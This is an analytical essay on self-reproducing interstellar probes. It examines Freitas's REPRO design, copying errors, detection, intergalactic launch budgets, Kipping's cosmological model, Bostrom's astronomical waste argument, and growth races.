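Ellery would limit the number of times a line of probes can reproduce, just as human cells can divide only a limited number of times. This is a better answer to Sagan and Newman, but it can undermine Tipler's conclusion. Ellery calculates that 24 generations are enough to produce 424 billion probes, about one for every star. But to reach the far side of the galaxy in 24 generations, a line of probes would have to travel more than 4,000 light-years per hop. With hops of 5.9 light-years, it would need about 17,000 generations, so a civilization cautious enough to set a low limit would never fill the galaxy.

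Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, expected that kind of caution. In his letter to Physics Today, he guessed that civilizations would keep their machines within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly 1,000 light-years. The galaxy could hold thousands of such regions with little overlap. Valdes and Freitas estimated that self-reproducing probes begin to outperform every alternative at about that distance from home, so a civilization that stopped there would give up most of the probes' advantage.

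### Would the copies keep working?

Freitas considered whether imperfect copying would cause the probes to evolve. Probes that copied themselves more accurately would leave more descendants, and chance errors might occasionally improve the design. He took the mutation rate of genes, about one in a million, as a guide and concluded that significant evolution would need at least a million generations, or about 10^9 years. He estimated that exploring the whole galaxy would take about 10^7 years, so the first waves of probes would change little.

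That estimate describes a typical line of descent, but the danger comes from rare ones. If probes made 100 billion copies and one in a million had an error in a given instruction, about 100,000 copies would have that error. Most would fail or behave normally, but Sagan and Newman's objection applies if even one works and ignores its limits on reproduction. Freitas's probes would store several copies of their memory and resolve differences by vote, making such errors much rarer than they are in genes. This protects the design better than his argument about time.

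He also imagined probes that reproduce sexually. Two would land on opposite sides of the same moon, compare their stored descriptions and edit them before building offspring. Evolution might then take only 1,000 to 10,000 generations, leaving time for separate species to develop, perhaps including predators and prey. According to Wiley, Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand argued that predatory probes would slow the expansion. Wiley replies that predators have to stop and reproduce as often as their prey, so they could not catch probes already moving outwards at full speed.

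Errors in hardware are harder to prevent than errors in data. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, points out that machines cut, weld and weigh with limited accuracy, and that a slightly inaccurate machine may build a worse successor. In his model, the quality of a probe after n generations is

S = q^n,

where q is the share of its quality that each generation passes on. Copying takes longer as quality falls, and stops when S reaches 10%.

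Kowald set q at 0.95, the first copying time at 500 years, the speed at a hundredth of light speed and the distance between stars at 5 light-years. With these values, the probes cover their first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000. They never get beyond 225 light-years, the distance they would reach after 45 generations. To cross the galaxy in hops of 5.9 light-years under the same rule, they could lose no more than about 0.014% of their quality per generation, or about 0.2% with hops of 100 light-years.

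Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as faithful as the designers wish. But these codes, like Freitas's voted memories, protect stored data, and Kowald's probes deteriorate even if that data stays intact. Freitas's design also includes inspection robots, called Verifiers, which test samples of every machine's output against the specifications. If their instruments stay accurate, each generation can start from the original tolerances instead of inheriting its parent's faults. Freitas does not explain how the Verifiers would stay accurate.

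Kowald accepts that a probe could avoid this decline, as living cells do when they make proteins accurately enough. But he argues that nobody would want to build such an accurate probe, because mortal engineers care about results from nearby stars within a few thousand years, and a less accurate probe copies itself sooner. His explanation for the empty solar system therefore depends on motives as much as on engineering. Bostrom's reply applies again, since a single civilization with more patience would be enough to fill the galaxy.

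### Would we notice?

Wiley estimates how many probes should be in the solar system. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever existed, including colonies, by the fraction that launch probes, the number of missions each one starts, and the share of the galaxy that each mission reaches, and gets between 100 and 100 billion probes. Even the low figure is based on 100,000 societies, so the estimate holds only if civilizations are common, and if they are very rare, the absence of known probes needs no explanation.

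Freitas argued in 1983 that a probe would be hard to spot if it had already arrived. Kowald agrees, because its purpose would probably be to gather data, not to communicate. He still considers large asteroids the best places to look, and notes that NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of a probe on the two largest, Ceres and Vesta. Ellery reports that images of the Moon at a resolution of half a metre show no alien artefacts, but acknowledges that nobody has mapped the whole solar system well enough to rule them out. Detecting objects the size of a person would require images of about 10,000 carbon-rich asteroids at a resolution of 10 cm. This gap in the evidence weakens his conclusion that there are no other civilizations.

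REPRO would be easy to miss. Freitas names Himalia and Elara, two small outer moons of Jupiter, as places where an alien probe might land. No spacecraft has photographed either moon up close, so a mining pit 40 km across could have escaped notice. Tipler suggested looking for the waste heat of such machines, but FACTORY's power plants supply only 5,000 MW, about 1% of the sunlight falling on a moon 100 km across at Jupiter's distance. FACTORY might also have shut down millions of years ago.

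A probe designed to get our attention would be easy to notice. Tipler joked that it could put a thousand-mile-wide "Drink Coca-Cola" sign in orbit around Earth. A probe that copied itself without limit would also be conspicuous. Freitas calculated that if SEED grew for 1,500 years instead of 500, its output of new ships would use up the whole moon in 33 years. The absence of visible probes is therefore good evidence against probes that advertise themselves or consume everything they find, but weak evidence against a REPRO that makes a few copies and stops.

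Whether probes would behave so modestly depends partly on their makers' ethics. Freitas asked whether a civilization owns its sun and planets, and whether a probe may use matter from another system without permission. He also asked whether it matters if the inhabitants are intelligent or have advanced technology, and whether the makers should program the probe to respond in a particular way when it finds life. The material loss would be tiny, since a typical gas giant holds enough fuel for about 10^13 such ships. Even so, he expected humans to try to destroy or disable a probe that reproduced on one of Jupiter's moons without permission.

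Ellery considers it ethical for a probe to take resources that are unused or on lifeless bodies, and thinks it should otherwise negotiate a trade. Tipler suggested that civilizations might agree to build colonies only around stars without inhabited planets. A rule that protected only intelligent beings would not explain why there are no probes here, because Earth had no intelligent beings for almost all of its history. To explain that, the rule would have to protect microbes as well, and every civilization that launched probes would have to follow it.

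## Expansion beyond the galaxy, the cost of delay, and colonization run by AI

Galaxies lie millions of light-years apart, so a probe traveling between them spends far longer in flight than copying itself. Its mass then matters more than its copying time, because the senders must supply more energy to launch a heavier probe. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that energy for a civilization that wants to reach every galaxy it can. They used REPRO's mass as an upper limit for the self-copying machine.

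In their plan, machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power electromagnetic guns that launch the probes, so each probe carries a rocket only for braking. After landing in its target galaxy, a probe builds more collectors and sends a second wave to the stars there. Two or three generations of probes reach every star, while REPRO would need about 17,000 short hops to cross one galaxy.

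With fusion rockets, the probes leave at 80% of the speed of light and can reach 762 million galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range. Armstrong and Sandberg send two probes to each galaxy in case dust destroys one. Each probe weighs 15 tonnes at launch. Almost all of that is the rocket, and the self-copying machine weighs 30 grams. The launches take 1.37×10^30 joules, about an hour of the Sun's output. Losses in the collectors and guns raise this to six hours.

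Armstrong and Sandberg base the figure of 30 grams on acorns. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and each can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. The extra mass allows for a computer and manipulator arms. Nobody has designed such a machine, so Armstrong and Sandberg ask readers to keep the upper limit in mind too, which they take from Freitas.

### REPRO as an upper limit

Armstrong and Sandberg round SEED's mass up to 500 tonnes and treat that as a reasonable upper bound for a workable replicator. They write that apart from fusion power and basic AI, Freitas's assumptions were "extraordinarily conservative in all respects".

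The 500-tonne figure for SEED is a useful estimate from the only detailed design of its kind, but a working replicator could be heavier. Freitas assumed full closure and tenfold improvements in refineries, computers and power plants. If refineries alone did not improve, SEED would weigh about 1,440 tonnes, and modern data storage would save only about 54 tonnes of that.

Armstrong and Sandberg also give the copying time as 500 years and attribute most of it to slow fuel collection. But the time from landing to the first launch is 1,000 years, and fuel explains only part of it. The machines that collect and carry fuel make up 61% of the machinery Freitas itemized for FACTORY, but only 13% of SEED's. Without them, FACTORY would be half as heavy, and SEED would reach that size one doubling sooner, saving 52 years. If FACTORY instead kept its full mass and replaced them with more of its other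 machines, it could build the ship in about 250 years. Fuel collection therefore adds much more time to the building phase than to the growth phase, when most of SEED's mass is used for refining and chip-making.

### The launch budget with a heavier seed

A braking rocket multiplies every kilogram of payload. If the rocket's exhaust speed is w and the probe has to slow down from speed v, the ratio of its mass before braking to its mass afterwards is

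exp[artanh(v/c) ÷ (w/c)],

where c is the speed of light. For fusion, Armstrong and Sandberg take w as 8.4% of light speed, which gives a ratio of about 456,000 at v = 0.8c. A probe carrying the 443-tonne SEED would weigh about 200 million tonnes at launch, 19 times as much as REPRO. Launching all the probes would take about 10,000 years of the Sun's full output instead of six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg's own table gives 11,400 years for a replicator of 500 tonnes.

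These probes would need about 0.3% of the fuel that Freitas estimated a typical gas giant holds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a fuel of deuterium and tritium, but tritium decays into helium-3 with a half-life of 12 years. The probes would therefore arrive with deuterium and helium-3, the fuel chosen for Daedalus, which yields about as much energy.

The fission version fails because the probes would need over 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate Mercury contains, even though their table gives this version only 938 years with a 500-tonne replicator.

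The result for fusion is also very sensitive to engine performance. In Muehlhauser's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg said that with a 500-tonne replicator, a fusion reactor 45% less efficient would make the launch take a billion years. This is roughly right if the exhaust speed falls by 45%, in which case the launch takes about 450 million years and the probes together weigh more than twice as much as the Earth. But if the energy released by the fuel falls by 45%, the exhaust speed falls by only 26%, and the launch takes about a million years.

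Dust is also a problem for large probes. Armstrong and Sandberg expect a probe travelling the longest routes at 99% of light speed to hit about 3.4 dangerous grains per square centimetre of its cross-section. They pack the small probe into one square centimetre and send 40 copies. A probe with a cross-section of one square metre would hit 34,000 such grains, so sending more copies would not help. It would have to survive the impacts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume, without a calculation, that a heavy probe could carry enough shielding.

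If the engines and shielding work, a civilization could still launch REPRO-sized seeds to hundreds of millions of galaxies in far less time than the billions of years the flights would take. Armstrong and Sandberg add that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. That would reduce the 10,000 years to between 10 and 100. The six-hour figure, however, depends on a 30-gram machine that nobody knows how to build.

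### Could probes have filled the universe already?

If humans could reach other galaxies, older civilizations elsewhere could have reached ours. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, calculates how few of them it would take to fill the universe. David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, gives every galaxy the same small chance λ per year of starting a wave of probes. The wave spreads in all directions, and any galaxy it reaches stops producing observers. The share of galaxies filled by time t is

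f = 1 − exp[−λ(t − t₀) − λn ∫V(t′) dt′].

Here t₀ is the earliest time a wave can start, n is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and the integral runs from t₀ to t. V(t′) is the volume of space from which a wave that started at t′ would have reached a given galaxy by t. The first term in the exponent covers waves that start in that galaxy, and the second covers waves that arrive from outside.

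Kipping prefers a starting time of 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows intelligence as long to evolve as it took on Earth. If one galaxy in a million has ever started a wave of probes travelling at a tenth of light speed, the probes fill half the universe by today. If waves could start only after 7.3 billion years, the same result requires one galaxy in 240,000. For probes travelling near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough.

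The model sets the copying time to zero, which makes little difference. At the density Kipping assumes, neighbouring galaxies are about 15 million light-years apart, so a flight between them at a tenth of light speed takes 150 million years. A thousand-year stop to make copies lengthens that by less than 0.001%, and even 390,000 years, the copying time without a growth phase, adds only 0.3%. Durability is a much bigger problem. REPRO's machines have to survive a flight of 51 years, and a flight between galaxies is about three million times as long.

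A reader of Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article about Kipping's model, objected that papers of this kind cannot show whether anyone could build such a probe from real materials. If nobody can, λ is zero and the universe will never contain such probes.

Kipping himself discusses another objection. If probes remove observers wherever they go, every observer lives in a region they have not reached, even in a universe that is 99.9% full, so our existence alone is weak evidence about λ. He replies with the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule of anthropic reasoning that gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligent life arises in proportion to λ, the number of observers left is greatest when probes have filled about 63% of the universe, so on that rule we should expect such waves to exist. But Kipping acknowledges that there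 is no settled theory of anthropic reasoning. His argument also applies only to probes that make galaxies uninhabitable, which a REPRO that made a few copies and stopped would not do.

### What a thousand years of delay costs

Slow copying also postpones whatever the senders want to do with the stars. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the value lost while the resources of space go unused. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10^13 stars. If computers around each star performed 10^42 operations per second and a simulated human mind needed 10^17, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. Every century of delay would then mean about 10^38 fewer lives. With 10 billion biological humans per star instead, the loss would still be more than 10 trillion lives for each second of delay.

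Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. If the resources stay usable for L years, each year of delay loses one year of use, while cutting the risk of never colonizing by one percentage point gains 0.01 × L years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk worth over 10 million years of delay. Existential risk here covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

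At that rate, a delay of 1,000 years is worth at most 0.0001 of a percentage point, or one chance in a million. But this counts REPRO's copying time only once. With short hops, the stops on the way to the farthest stars in the galaxy add up to about 17 million years, so that delay is worth up to 1.7 percentage points. With hops of 100 light-years, the figure is at most 0.1. A civilization that accepts Bostrom's argument would therefore have a good reason to build probes for long flights, but hardly any reason to take risks to launch the first one sooner.

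The term originally meant the loss from expanding late, but according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use it for the loss if humanity never expands at all.

In *How big is the cosmic endowment?*, a passage of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) extended the calculation to everything humanity could reach. He estimated 6×10^18 stars for probes travelling at half the speed of light and 2×10^20 at 99%. Dividing each figure by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of galaxies reachable at that speed gives about 50 billion stars per galaxy, so the two estimates agree. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* gives a similar total of 4×10^20. Starting 1,000 years later would lose fewer than a thousand of the 4 billion galaxies reachable at 99% of light speed.

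The main objection to these calculations is that they count people who never come to exist as a loss. On what Bostrom calls a person-affecting view, extinction is bad only because it harms people who exist at some time. If nobody now alive will see other stars settled, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life. That is a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, but it does not outweigh every other concern.

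Bostrom answers that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit if medicine learns to stop ageing. Speed then matters much more, because these people could die while waiting. REPRO would be a poor choice for them, since its first offspring leaves Barnard's Star more than 1,000 years after the original launch.

The sums also depend on giving the distant future nearly full weight. Bostrom says his conclusion still holds with some discounting, but a discount of only 0.1% a year sharply lowers his exchange rate between risk and delay. Cutting risk by one percentage point is then worth about 10 years of delay instead of 10 million.

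These arguments rely on REPRO less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Armstrong and Sandberg use its mass, and Kipping cites Freitas for the general idea of a self-copying machine that could spread through the galaxy. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites Freitas only for a book on nanomedicine, and the 2014 passage assumes "sophisticated von Neumann probes" without specifying a design. An error in Freitas's refinery figures would not change their totals, though all the arguments need some machine that can copy itself.

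### Computers that run an industry alone

REPRO also needs a machine that can operate without people for a thousand years. Its computers must choose a moon from orbit, direct survey satellites, plan the growth of SEED, schedule repairs and deal with emergencies. At Barnard's Star, a probe would wait 12 years for an answer from home, so operators could help with a slow decline in the machinery but not with an accident. Every later generation of probes would be farther away.

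Freitas estimated the mass of these computers from Daedalus's, without designing them. Daedalus had 10 tonnes of computers for a payload of 450 tonnes, and its designers expected them to be capable of "lateral thinking and intuition". Freitas judged that REPRO's would have to be at least ten times as complex, but assumed that technology would also improve tenfold, so he kept Daedalus's ratio of computer mass to payload. That gave 7,610 tonnes for FACTORY and just under 10 tonnes for SEED, excluding its stored data. The estimate covers only the mass of the hardware, not what programs it would run or whether they could cope with unforeseen faults.

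Armstrong and Sandberg's phrase "basic AI" understates this task. Sandberg was more cautious in his interview with Muehlhauser, listing the AI needed for mining and building in space as a subject for further work. He suggested that less than human-level intelligence might be enough, since many animals build elaborate structures without much general intelligence. This may hold for digging and hauling, but it is less convincing for rebuilding a chip plant after an unfamiliar failure.

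In *The future of humanity*, Bostrom (2009) expected machine intelligence and advanced nanotechnology to make self-reproducing probes economical. He added that "a space colonization race could ensue". How much an early start would help in such a race depends mostly on how fast the machines multiply at home.

### Growth at home and the race outward

Freitas considered letting SEED grow in our own solar system first. The builders would pay for one SEED instead of a whole starship, rehearse the most important part of the mission, and get their first starship from the resulting FACTORY. He objected that the machines would consume part of the solar system and that the test would take about 1,000 years.

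Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for dismantling Mercury is much faster. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels. The energy they collect lifts material into space, where machines turn it into more collectors, and the process uses up the whole planet in 31 years. The collecting area grows by a factor of about 4×10^16, which is 55 doublings, or about one every seven months.

| Doubling time | From SEED to FACTORY (781-fold) | Thirty doublings (a billionfold) | From 1 km² of panels to the full swarm |
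|---|---|---|---|
| 52 years (REPRO) | 500 years | 1,560 years | 2,900 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 30 years | 55 years |
| 7 months (Mercury plan) | 5 years | 17 years | 31 years |

The two designs differ so much because different things limit their growth. Armstrong and Sandberg count energy and a five-year processing delay as limits, and assume that the mining and manufacturing machinery keeps pace. They make the collectors mainly from iron and expect half of Mercury to be usable, so a kilogram of collector takes two kilograms of rock. A kilogram of SEED's machinery takes 27 tonnes, because the refineries must extract rare elements for it. The machines that build the collectors would also need some of those elements, which the Mercury plan doesn't account for.

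Better AI alone would therefore not achieve a doubling time of one year, because a more capable computer would not make a refinery process rock 52 times faster. The two main limits on SEED's growth are its need for scarce elements and the time it takes to make chips. AI could help more by redesigning the machines to use common elements and finding faster ways to make chips.

If growth did become that fast, a short lead would be decisive. Suppose two groups start with equal machines, one ten years before the other. When the second group begins, the first is only 14% ahead at REPRO's rate, but about a thousand times larger with one doubling a year. At that size, it may control the best sites and much of the sunlight, and could prevent the second group from launching anything. Sandberg named possible first-mover advantages in the solar system as an open question, because they might tempt rivals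 into an arms race.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe a similar incentive on a larger scale. A civilization with no use for distant galaxies might still send probes to occupy them, to stop its own dissidents from escaping or because it fears others will get there first. Sandberg also wanted to know whether defenders could keep probes out of a galaxy they already held, since arriving first would be worth much less if they could not. The follow-up paper, *Space races*, examines how much of its resources a civilization should use to expand faster, since those resources are then unavailable at the destination.

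A head start gained by copying probes faster matters very little on a long enough flight. Travelling a billion light-years at 80% of light speed takes 1.25 billion years. A rival that launched 1,000 years later would still arrive first if its probes were one part in a million faster.
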